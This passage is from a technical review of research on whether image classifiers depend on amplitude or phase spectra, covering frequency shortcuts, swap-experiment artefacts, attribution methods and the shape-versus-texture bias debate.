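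Şirin and colleagues explain that low frequencies carry background effects such as shading and the camera's response, which a network learns easily and then relies on while neglecting fine detail. The removal test probably overstates this reliance. The lowest frequency in a cosine transform is the mean brightness, and deleting it produces pictures unlike anything in the training set, which is why Abello and colleagues didn't remove it. The retraining test avoids this problem because the new networks are trained on filtered pictures. A milder problem is that the experimenters rescaled each filtered dataset to a standard spread of pixel values, which strengthens the remaining fine detail and may explain some of the improvement.

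The difference grew when conditions changed. Artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, cut the accuracy of ordinary networks by as much as 70 percent, and training without low frequencies recovered up to 40. Blur barely affected the ordinary networks because it removes high frequencies. The networks trained without low frequencies did better or worse under blur depending on the task, since they relied on the detail that blur removes.

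### The band that people use

A person can recognise a house number from 6 percent of its frequencies, but that does not show which frequencies people normally use. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* with critical band masking, a method from hearing research. The experimenter adds noise to a frequency band instead of deleting it. If recognition gets worse, the observer needs that band.

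They had 14 people and 76 networks classify grey, low-contrast ImageNet pictures into 16 everyday categories. They added noise to the pictures at four strengths, one octave (a doubling of frequency) at a time. The seven octaves were centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per picture. For each octave, they estimated the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50 percent. They then fitted a bell curve to these thresholds to get the observer's "channel", and used the curve's width at half height as the bandwidth.

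The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a transformer, to nearly 6, for a convolutional network with adversarial training. Networks therefore fail on noise at coarse or fine scales that doesn't affect people. The exact figures for the widest channels are uncertain, because the centres of the tested octaves span only six octaves.

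Networks with narrower channels tended to make more decisions by shape when shape and texture conflicted. The channel's width, position and sensitivity together explained 51 percent of the variation in this preference between networks. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the channel might also make networks more robust, but in their own data on adversarial pictures, the more robust versions of a ResNet-50 given different amounts of adversarial training had wider channels.

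A wide channel may mean that a network draws information from more of the spectrum than people do, and is not evidence that it uses the wrong frequencies. Noise masking also measures how easily noise in a band disturbs the network, which may differ from how much useful information the network takes from that band. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results even in people. Like deleting frequencies, adding noise disturbs amplitudes and phases together.

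### When a frequency cue is a shortcut

In most research on the subject, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. A small set of frequencies that is enough for recognition is not necessarily a shortcut. For example, the mesh of a window screen is a regular pattern, so a few frequencies can capture most of it. Since the mesh is what makes the object a window screen, a network that recognises the class by those frequencies is using a real property of the class.

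Zebra stripes are a harder case. They mislead the network on striped clothes, an error it would avoid if it also had to detect an animal. The horse test is weaker evidence against the network than it seems, because the network could choose only among its ten original classes, and "zebra" was scored as the correct answer for a horse. Stripes are the most obvious difference between the two animals, so a network that does not label a cartoon horse a zebra is arguably right.

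Whether a cue is a shortcut also doesn't depend on whether people can see it. The high-frequency patterns that Wang, Wu and colleagues describe would be legitimate cues wherever they reliably accompany the class, and would become shortcuts once compression or a different camera removed them.

Şirin and colleagues use a stricter test, which doesn't require testing the network under new conditions. They call low frequencies a shortcut only if the network depends mainly on them and a new network trained without them does better on ordinary test pictures. By this standard, low frequencies are a shortcut for colon tissue, where the network had left better evidence unused. They are not a shortcut for satellite images or pictures of galaxies, where removing them lowered accuracy by about 1 percent. But when those pictures were corrupted, for example by fog or blur, removing low frequencies raised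 accuracy by 3 to 7 percent, so the same frequencies are useful on clear pictures and become a shortcut on corrupted ones.

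## What swapping and removing spectra can show

Deleting a frequency removes both its amplitude and its phase, so it can't settle the dispute over which of the two a classifier relies on. That evidence has to come from swaps and from tests that destroy only one spectrum. These tests give clear numbers, but factors other than the classifier's reliance on a cue also affect them.

### Three outcomes

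A network that rarely predicts the phase donor's class may be following amplitude, or it may be predicting a class that belongs to neither donor. Yıldırım defines separate rates for predicting the phase donor's class, the amplitude donor's class and any other class, whereas Garity and colleagues report only the first.

The third outcome can be common. In one of Yıldırım's exchanges at the first block of ResNet-50, 48 percent of the answers matched neither picture. Reporting the phase donor's share of only the remaining answers can also be misleading. If a network's answers matched the phase donor in 3 percent of mixtures and the amplitude donor in 1 percent, its phase share would be 75 percent, even though 96 percent of its answers matched neither.

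### An amplitude swap is the smaller change

Natural images have similar amplitude spectra, so exchanging amplitudes usually changes a picture less than exchanging phases. As a simplified model, suppose that two pictures' coefficients at some frequency are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, with mean squared amplitude P. Giving one picture the other's amplitude then changes its coefficient by a mean squared distance of (2 − π/2)P, or about 0.43P, while giving it the other's phase changes it by 2P. By Parseval's theorem, the total squared change in the pixels is proportional to the total squared change in the coefficients, so the phase swap produces nearly five times as much squared pixel change.

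A mixture is therefore close to its phase donor before any network processes it. In the earlier four-sample example, the mixture of b's amplitudes and a's phases has a cosine of 0.97 with a and 0.03 with b. Yıldırım's proof about cosines covers Fourier spectra as well as signs, so 0.97 is also the cosine between the amplitude spectra of a and b.

The same calculation can also be used to compare amplitude changes with phase noise. Random angles of up to w radians in either direction change a coefficient by (2 − 2 sin(w)/w)P on average. This matches the 0.43P of an amplitude swap at about 67 degrees, yet observers in Wichmann and colleagues' study still found animals almost perfectly with angles of up to 90 degrees. People may therefore do well with amplitude swaps partly because the change is modest. Replacing each amplitude with the average, as Geirhos and colleagues did, is an even smaller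 change, equivalent to phase noise of up to about 46 degrees. Comparing a network's score on that test with its score at 180 degrees of phase noise therefore can't fairly show that phase matters more. Comparing people with networks on the same test is still fair, because both get the same pictures.

This imbalance also makes the revolver that a network labelled a jigsaw puzzle somewhat stronger evidence that networks use amplitude. If that mixture, like most, was closer in pixel values to the image that supplied its phase, the network chose the label of the jigsaw puzzle, which supplied the amplitudes, even though the mixture was closer to the revolver. But pixel distance is a crude measure of what matters to a network, since adversarial images can change its label with very small changes to the pixels.

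### Damage from the recombination itself

Recombined images also contain flaws that no training photograph has. Some arise because the Fourier transform treats a picture as if its top joined its bottom. A photograph of bright sky above dark ground therefore has a sharp border where the two edges meet, which does not exist in the scene. Strong waves in the photograph's spectrum produce this border. With another picture's phases, these waves no longer line up at the frame and can appear as stripes inside the picture. Fading the picture out towards its edges before the transform reduces the problem but loses some of the scene.

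Clipping can also change the amplitude spectrum that the experimenter meant to test. The mixture (−0.08, 0.5, 3.08, 0.5) contains a negative value, which screens and ordinary image files cannot represent. If the permitted range is 0 to 3, the nearest valid signal is (0, 0.5, 3, 0.5), whose amplitude at frequency 1 is 3 instead of 3.16.

Swapping amplitudes separately in each colour channel can also change an image's colours. At the border of a grey object, red, green and blue change in the same place and by the same amount. After the swap, these changes no longer match, and the border takes on a tint. The DC terms also carry over the amplitude donor's average colour. A network that recognises frogs partly by their greenness might choose the amplitude donor's class for that reason alone, and the experimenter would count this as reliance on the amplitude spectrum.

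A wave with zero amplitude has no phase, which is why Chen and colleagues had to fill in missing values. The phases of weak waves are also unreliable, because rounding pixels to whole numbers adds an error of about 9 to each coefficient of a 32 by 32 picture. This error largely determines the phase of any wave with a much smaller amplitude. In the original picture, such waves are too faint to matter. But if a smooth picture of sky supplies the phases and a picture of gravel supplies the amplitudes, the swap gives these waves large amplitudes, and their meaningless phases produce strong, visible noise.

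Any of these flaws can make a network fail without revealing which cue it normally uses. Yıldırım notes that randomising the phases inside a network takes its hidden values outside the range that real pictures produce, whereas substituting average magnitudes keeps them within it. This may explain part of the drop to 2 percent accuracy after randomising. Setting all magnitudes to 1 also ruined accuracy while leaving the phases intact, but this does not show that the phases carry no information.

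### Global waves and local filters

Better processing can reduce these flaws, but it can't remove a mismatch between the transform and the network. Each Fourier wave runs across the whole picture, while a filter in the first layer covers a patch a few pixels wide. Consider two signals of eight samples:

x = (1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0)

y = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 1, −1)

Since y is x shifted by four places, both have the same amplitude spectrum: 0, 1.08, 0, 2.61, 4, 2.61, 0 and 1.08. But the energy in the first four samples (the sum of their squares) is 4 for x and 0 for y.

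A network that measures only this energy ignores where the crests lie within its window, and would give the same answer if every 1 became −1 and every −1 became 1. Within that window it uses only amplitude. Yet in a swap test it would appear to rely entirely on phase, because combining x's amplitudes with y's phases gives y.

Conversely, a change in local phase can change global amplitude. The signals (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1) have the same amplitudes within each half and differ only in the sign of the second half, which is a change of phase within that half. But the global amplitude at frequency 4 is 8 for the first signal and 0 for the second. A network that compared the local phases of the two halves could therefore appear to rely on global amplitude.

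*Local phase* is the phase of structures in a small part of the picture. Researchers measure it with a Fourier transform restricted to a window, or with filters that respond to short stretches of a wave, such as complex wavelets and Gabor filters (*Modelling local-phase of images and textures*, 2018). Local amplitude is the strength of the same responses. A classifier that depends on global phase may be using local phase, the positions of regions with high local amplitude, or both. Yıldırım's exchange of spatial phase in ResNet-50's early feature maps leaves the same uncertainty. The exchange moved the filters' responses around, and the network's answers show that their arrangement matters, but the responses themselves may measure local amplitude.

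Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991), in *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude*, showed that window size affects whether phase or amplitude dominates what people see. They divided photographs into patches, transformed each patch separately and swapped the amplitude and phase spectra of corresponding patches. With large patches, the result resembled the photograph that supplied the phase, as in Oppenheim and Lim's demonstration, but with sufficiently small patches it resembled the one that supplied the amplitude. Blurring the photographs beforehand made amplitude more dominant.

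In the extreme case, a patch of one pixel has a single Fourier coefficient, the DC term, whose amplitude is the pixel's brightness and whose phase is always zero. Swapping amplitudes between two such patches therefore reproduces the patch that supplied the amplitude. But Morgan and colleagues report that the DC term was not the only reason for the effect in their small patches.

They explain the reversal by distinguishing a patch's position from its content. In a patchwise transform, each patch's position is fixed, and amplitude carries most of the textural information within it. In a global transform, only phase encodes position, so phase is needed to rebuild a localised feature such as an edge. A convolutional network also applies its filters at known positions, so the patchwise result is more relevant to its early layers. A network could therefore follow global phase in a swap and still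 base its decision on local amplitudes, in which case each camp would have described part of what it does.

### What a heat map of pixels leaves out

Many researchers study classifiers with attribution methods instead of altering pictures in this way. These methods score each part of an input by its contribution to the network's output, usually producing a heat map over the pixels. A heat map works well for a cue in one place, such as a dog's ear, but a wave across the whole picture involves nearly every pixel, so there is no single location to highlight.

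*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) demonstrates this with a simple network. Each input is a single wave, at about 1 cycle per second in one class and about 4 in the other. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 cycles per second and the other passes those above. The network applies a ReLU to each filter's output and averages the result over time. Over complete cycles, a wave of height a averages a/π after the ReLU, whatever its phase, so the network measures amplitude. A heat map over time highlights points at regular intervals, which hardly explains the decision. A map over frequencies highlights 1 cycle per second for the first class and 4 for the second.

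Both maps came from integrated gradients, a method that measures how sensitive the output is to each input value at points along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input. It then multiplies the average sensitivity to each value by the amount that value changed. Suppose the signal is (2, 0, 2, 0) and the score adds the first and third samples and subtracts the others, which gives 4. With a baseline of zeros, the method credits 2 points each to the first and third samples and none to the second and fourth. In the frequency domain, it credits all 4 points to the alternating wave. The credits add up to the full score in both cases, but only those in the frequency domain reveal the alternating pattern.

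The experimenter can get scores for frequencies by placing an inverse Fourier transform in front of the trained network. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, call this a virtual inspection layer. It leaves the network's outputs unchanged and requires no retraining. They applied it to a classifier that identified a speaker's sex from recordings, and found that the classifier relied mainly on a fundamental frequency of 180 to 200 hertz and its harmonics, which are typical of female voices. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to an anomaly detector for images, using the cosine transform instead of the Fourier transform.

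These methods still don't separate amplitude from phase. Vielhaben and colleagues calculate scores for the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient and add them, which leaves one score per frequency. When integrated gradients follows a straight line from zero to a coefficient A · exp(iφ), the amplitude grows from 0 to A while the phase stays at φ. The method therefore measures the effect of strengthening a wave that is already in its final position.

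To test phase, an experimenter could instead use a phase-scrambled copy of the picture as the baseline and rotate each phase back to its true angle while keeping the amplitudes fixed. The total credit would equal the network's score on the original picture minus its score on the scrambled copy. Kechris and colleagues' derivation allows such curved paths, although their definition uses a straight one.

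### Choosing what to delete

Attribution methods also need a way to remove a feature. Blacking out a pixel doesn't remove it, because black is a brightness value and may affect the network's output. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, argue that Fourier components avoid this problem, because setting a component's amplitude to zero removes it and leaves the others intact. To rank an image's components, they adjust the image to lower the network's error, then measure how well each component of the adjusted image correlates with the original. They report that vision transformers correctly classify 80 percent of ImageNet samples from 4 percent of the components.

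That figure is less surprising than it sounds, because most of a photograph's energy is in a few low frequencies. Zero is also not a neutral value for the network, even though it is neutral mathematically. A photograph stripped of most of its waves is unlike anything in the training set, and the remaining waves no longer combine into the same edges.

Wavelets offer a compromise between pixels and global waves. A wavelet is a short ripple with a particular scale and position, so its score indicates both where a feature is and how fine it is. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) computes how sensitive a class score is to each wavelet coefficient. In a picture of an elephant, coarse edges, medium-sized contours and fine texture all mattered around the trunk and ears, but no detail mattered in the background. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*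 (2023) obtains similar maps without gradients, by masking parts of the wavelet transform and observing how the prediction changes.

Summing the scores at each scale gives a profile of frequency bands without a separate filtering experiment. Across 1,000 ImageNet explanations, Kasmi and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than adversarially trained ones. But ordinary wavelet coefficients are real numbers, and a small shift of an edge can change both their size and their sign, so separating local amplitude from local phase requires complex wavelets. *Through a Steerable Lens* (2025) uses such a transform, the steerable pyramid, to change an image gradually towards another class by altering its local phases. In the same paper, altering global Fourier phases instead shifted or warped handwritten digits as a whole and sometimes made them less sharp.

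### The frequency of a heat map

Garity and colleagues used heat maps differently when they concluded that more accurate classifiers depend on lower frequencies. They took the Fourier transform of the heat map and measured how its energy is distributed. If E(ω) is the share of the energy at frequency ω, leaving out frequency zero, the score is

Λ = Σ ω · E(ω), summing over all ω.

A map with 70 percent of its energy at 1 cycle and 30 percent at 10 cycles scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, and transformers scored slightly lower than convolutional networks of equal accuracy.

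The frequencies in a heat map can differ from those the network uses in the picture. For example, the sensitivity of the checkerboard detector described earlier alternates between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel. Saliency, one of the three methods Garity and colleagues use, normally discards the sign, as in Kasmi and colleagues' definition. The resulting map is 1 everywhere and has no high-frequency energy, although the detector responds only to the finest detail.

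Network design also affects the maps. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine grain in gradient-based heat maps to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, and to striding, in which a filter skips positions. Max-pooling passes the whole gradient back to the pixel that had the largest value, which produces a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar rise in high-frequency energy at its pooling steps, so training can't be the cause. Filtering out high frequencies barely reduced how well the gradient predicted the network's response to small changes in its input.

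Garity and colleagues used three heat-map methods, all of which rely on gradients. Part of the difference they found between models may therefore reflect how each design shrinks its feature maps, which newer, more accurate models may do differently. Repeating the analysis with a gradient-free method, such as masking regions of the picture, would help to test this explanation.

### Drawing a class with phase alone

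Feature visualisation searches for an image that maximises the network's score for a class. An unrestricted search tends to fill the image with fine noise. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, prevent this by fixing the amplitude spectrum at the average over ImageNet photographs and adjusting only the phases. At each of 256 steps, they test random crops of the image with a little added noise, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

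Six other classifiers assigned the intended class to 82 to 97 percent of the images made for a ResNet, compared with 20 to 64 percent for images from an earlier method that also adjusts amplitudes. In a study with 174 people, participants who saw the new images were better at predicting which of two partly hidden photographs a network would respond to more strongly.

Since every image has the same amplitude spectrum, phase alone must produce the differences between classes. Fixing the amplitudes seems to lower the class score only a little. Without the random crops and noise, the search on one transformer reached a score of 11.7, compared with 12.4 for the earlier method, which could also adjust the amplitudes. The two methods differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.

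These images show that phase can drive a classifier, but they can't show that the classifier ignores amplitude, because the method never varies it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature might require an image with an unnatural spectrum. This would be true of a network that recognised a class by a strong peak at one frequency. A fixed global spectrum also still allows any amount of variation in local amplitude, as x and y show.

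### A fairer test

A better swap experiment would start with pictures that the network classifies correctly and pair each one with two amplitude donors, one from the same class and one from a different class. Recombination damages both mixtures, but only the different-class mixture contains conflicting information about the class. Suppose the network assigns the phase donor's class to 60 percent of the same-class mixtures and 50 percent of the different-class mixtures, and assigns the amplitude donor's class to 6 percent of the different-class mixtures. Recombination alone then lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, and the conflict lowers it by only 10 more. Without the same-class mixtures, an experimenter might attribute the whole 50-point drop to the conflicting amplitude. The two donors' amplitude spectra should differ from the original picture's by similar amounts, because otherwise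 the different-class mixture may simply be more damaged.

The experimenter would then make the following checks:

- Run the swap with the phase donor's own DC terms as well as with the amplitude donor's, to separate average colour and brightness from the rest of the spectrum.
- Lower the contrast beforehand so that no pixel needs clipping, and leave waves unchanged where the phase donor's amplitude is too small to give a reliable phase.
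- Add phase noise to other copies of the pictures, at a strength that changes the pixels as much as the amplitude swap did.
- Give the same mixtures to people, with the same choice of answers, and report all three outcomes for both.

The last step is to repeat the swap on patches, from the whole picture down to a few pixels. As the patches shrink, both people and networks must eventually give the amplitude donor's class, because with one-pixel patches the mixture is identical to the amplitude donor. The patch size at which their answers switch is the useful result. If a network switches at larger patches than people do, it depends more than they do on amplitude within regions of that size, even if both follow phase when the swap covers the whole picture.

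## Whether amplitude means texture and phase means shape

Amplitude within a small region sounds much like what people call texture, and a well-known line of research holds that convolutional networks prefer texture to shape. Put together, these ideas give a short argument for the amplitude view:

1. When an object's texture and shape point to different classes, convolutional networks follow the texture.
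2. Texture is in the amplitude spectrum, and shape is in the phase spectrum.
3. Convolutional networks therefore follow amplitude.

Researchers still dispute the first premise. The second is false for many textures, including those in the experiment that made the first one famous.

### A cat with elephant skin

That experiment is a conflict test by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, spread evenly over 16 everyday categories. The textures for animals were usually patches of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects were often pictures full of the object, such as many bottles together. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

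They then combined objects and textures using style transfer, which adjusts an image until it has the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another. ResNet-50 labelled one mixture, with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, an Indian elephant with 63.9 percent confidence. People saw each of the 1,280 mixtures for 200 milliseconds and chose a category. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

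| Observer | Share of shape-or-texture decisions that went to shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

This share, called the shape bias, leaves out every answer that matched neither cue. In a later test on these pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape's class for 11.7 percent and the texture's class for 48.4 percent, so about 40 percent of its answers matched neither.

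Geirhos and colleagues also gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these restyled pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent. The convolutional design therefore does not force a network to prefer texture.

One possible reason ordinary training leads to that preference is that small details are enough for the task. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a variant of ResNet-50 called BagNet, which collects evidence from small squares of the picture and ignores where each square lies. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among its five best guesses for 87.6 percent of pictures. With squares 17 pixels wide, it did about as well as AlexNet. This strategy fails on the repainted pictures. When Geirhos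 and colleagues trained and tested a BagNet with 9-pixel squares on those pictures, its top-five accuracy was 10.0 percent, compared with 70.0 percent on ordinary ImageNet.

BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of an object's parts, though an ordinary ResNet-50 may work differently. Their success also provides little evidence about amplitude, because a BagNet ignores how the squares of an image are arranged but still uses the arrangement of pixels within each square. A 33-pixel square can hold an eye or part of a wheel, and the network needs phase to tell an eye from a blur with the same amplitudes.

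### Where the preference comes from

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. It used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from many S's. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

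They traced much of the preference to the way people prepare the training pictures. In standard training, the program cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a dog photograph often shows fur but no outline. Networks that always saw the centre of the picture instead had a higher shape bias, 28.4 percent against 19.5 for ResNet-50. Hermann and colleagues then added further changes one after another:

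| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named the shape's class | Named the texture's class | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random pieces | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Also colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Also no piece smaller than 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Also more frequent distortion and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

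The network's preference reversed without any paintings, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. So the first premise describes networks trained in a particular way, and the argument shows at most that those networks follow amplitude.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) rejects even this narrower premise. It identifies three faults in the conflict test. The transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of contour. It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. And people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also argue that a network can follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is conspicuous, even if the network hardly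 relies on it to classify ordinary pictures.

They ran removal tests instead, on 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and for local shape they used a 6 by 6 grid. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges. To remove colour, they turned the pictures grey. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a share of accuracy on the original pictures:

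| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on captioned images) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

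Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88 percent depended more on local shape than on texture. Exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls.

The ranking of cues changed with the kind of image, so no single ranking holds for all convolutional classifiers. ResNet-50s trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images lost much more accuracy when the experimenters smoothed the texture. The texture result is unsurprising, because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above.

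The figure of 27.6 percent calls for caution because shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying them onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0 percent of its accuracy with the false edges alone and 6.9 percent with full shuffling. About half of the loss thus appeared without shuffling, although the false edges also interrupt some real contours.

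A larger problem is that the meaning of "local shape" is unclear. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so each piece of the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A BagNet uses squares of 33 pixels, and only about 2 percent of the possible squares fall inside a single piece. Shuffling would therefore damage nearly all of them, even though a BagNet does not use how the parts of an object fit together. Burgert and colleagues would count the resulting drop in accuracy as reliance on local shape, while Geirhos and colleagues treat BagNets as evidence for texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same at every position, and such a region may contain small shapes such as bottles. For Burgert and colleagues, texture means repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and their filter removes mostly the fine detail. A zebra's stripes would largely survive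 the filter because they have strong edges.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which features count as texture and which count as shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a ResNet-50 that, after basic training, depends heavily on structures a few dozen pixels wide and much less on the overall outline.

### Replies to the removal test

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply destroy more information about the class than smoothing does. To compare equal amounts of damage, they describe each picture by the sizes of its wavelet coefficients and measure how well these separate the classes. The measure, J, is the spread between the class averages divided by the spread of pictures around their own class average. The damage done by an alteration is

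1 − J(altered pictures)/J(original pictures).

For example, if J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy on blurred pictures than on pictures warped to disrupt shape. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture after all.

Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as matching the damage, so the matching may not be what reversed the result. They replaced shuffling with smooth warping, and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which softens contours as well as texture. Even before matching, at the example settings they report, four of the five networks lost more accuracy to blur than to warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64 percent of its accuracy under blur and 72 percent under warping.

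The damage scale also has a weakness. Jiang and colleagues fit it to the same 800 pictures they use it on, with up to 512 numbers per picture. At 512, a linear fit would explain about 64 percent of the variation in the labels (512/799) even if the labels were random. The scale may therefore register any change to those pictures as damage, whether or not the change removes information about the class. Warping moves details to new places, so it could receive a high damage score while leaving the object easy to recognise.

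In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examine the conflict test and find its pictures hard to read. People agreed well on the shapes but poorly on the textures. Kim and colleagues also object that the shape bias does not show how often a network recognises either cue, because it is a ratio.

Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 pictures from 20 classes. Ten classes, such as hourglasses, appear as shape without texture, and the other ten, such as strawberries, as texture without shape. Each picture's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class among the network's guesses, so a correct first guess scores 1 and a correct fourth guess 0.25. Texture contributed 49 percent of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score, whereas the old pictures gave a texture preference of 77 percent. However, the new pictures contain no conflict between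 shape and texture. Kim and colleagues also chose classes that both people and networks could recognise, and other classes might have given a less even score.

Ordinary training seems to make networks choose texture over shape in pictures like the cat with elephant skin. It is unsettled how much the same networks need texture to recognise an ordinary cat, and the answer depends on how the texture is removed. *The Shape of Events* (2026) also distinguishes preferring texture from needing it, describing its network's higher shape bias as a shift in preference and using shuffled pictures as a complementary test.

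### Textures that need phase

Even a strong preference for texture would support the amplitude view only if amplitude determined texture. One can test this by scrambling a texture's phases and looking at the result. Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011) use this procedure in *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization* to make new textures from a sample. It works for what they call micro-textures, typically grainy surfaces such as sand, which look much the same with any set of phases. Galerne's (2022) lecture slides, *Random fields for texture synthesis*, also show failures on macro-textures, which have larger visible parts.

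A brick wall is a macro-texture. Scrambling the phases of its image breaks up the sharp mortar lines and leaves a cloudy pattern with roughly the right spacing and direction but no bricks. Lace loses its threads and holes in the same way. The small network that Ricci and colleagues trained to tell lace from cotton learned to use phase.

Repeating the signals from the four-sample example makes simple striped textures. The signal (3, 1, 0, 0) gives bright stripes with a dim band on one side, and (−0.08, 0.5, 3.08, 0.5) gives bright stripes with a dim band on each side. The two textures have the same amplitudes, so amplitude does not determine even how brightness varies across a stripe.

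Models of texture can depend on phase as well as amplitude. The vision researcher Béla Julesz conjectured that low-order statistics could describe textures, and later models used richer sets of statistics (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*). Portilla and Simoncelli's model of 2000 matches correlations among wavelet coefficients. A correlation between the raw outputs of two filters, averaged over the whole picture, depends only on the picture's Fourier amplitude. But the model also correlates the sizes of the coefficients, ignoring each coefficient's own sign or phase. Taking the size is a nonlinear step, like a ReLU, and it makes these correlations depend on the picture's Fourier phase.

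The model that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge proposed in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) takes its statistics from a network trained to recognise objects. For each pair of feature maps i and j in a layer, it computes

G(i, j) = (1/M) · Σ Fᵢ(k) · Fⱼ(k), summing over all M positions k.

The table of these values is called the Gram matrix. It records which features tend to occur together but not where. To make a new sample of a texture, the algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices match those of the original.

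The Gram matrix also depends on phase, because the feature maps have passed through a ReLU. Take the two striped signals and the earlier filter, which subtracts each sample's left neighbour from it, and let i and j be the same map. Without a ReLU, G is 3.5 for both signals. With a ReLU, it is 2.25 for (3, 1, 0, 0) and 1.75 for the other signal. The Gram matrix can therefore differ between textures with identical amplitude spectra.

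This matters for the first premise because the style transfer that produced the cat with elephant skin matches Gram matrices. The "texture" it transferred therefore included statistics that depend on phase as well as the amplitude spectrum, and the networks may have used either or both. Scrambling the phases of the elephant skin before the transfer could show which. If networks still classified the cat as an elephant as often, amplitude would be enough to explain their classifications.

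Gram matrices also describe texture using one network's features, which may differ from what people see. De Paolis and colleagues showed 51 people three textures at a time for 200 milliseconds and asked which was the odd one out. The features of three transformers predicted the answers better than those of VGG-19, the convolutional network Gatys and colleagues used to build their model. This comparison with people was limited to braided textures and a single convolutional network.

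The second premise also equates shape with phase, which is no more exact. An object's width affects its amplitudes. In a row of four pixels, a single bright pixel (1, 0, 0, 0) has the amplitudes 1, 1, 1 and 1, while two adjacent ones (1, 1, 0, 0) have 2, 1.41, 0 and 1.41. A standing bottle and one lying on its side therefore have different amplitude spectra. Phase carries the edges of bricks and threads as well as the outlines of objects, so a network that assigns a swapped image to the phase donor's class may be recognising the donor's texture.

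### Shape bias and following the phase donor

The two distinctions could still be correlated, even if they are not identical. Garity and colleagues measured how often about 150 classifiers followed the phase donor in their swap test, and measured the same classifiers' shape bias on the pictures made by Geirhos and colleagues. Classifiers with a higher shape bias generally followed the phase donor more often.

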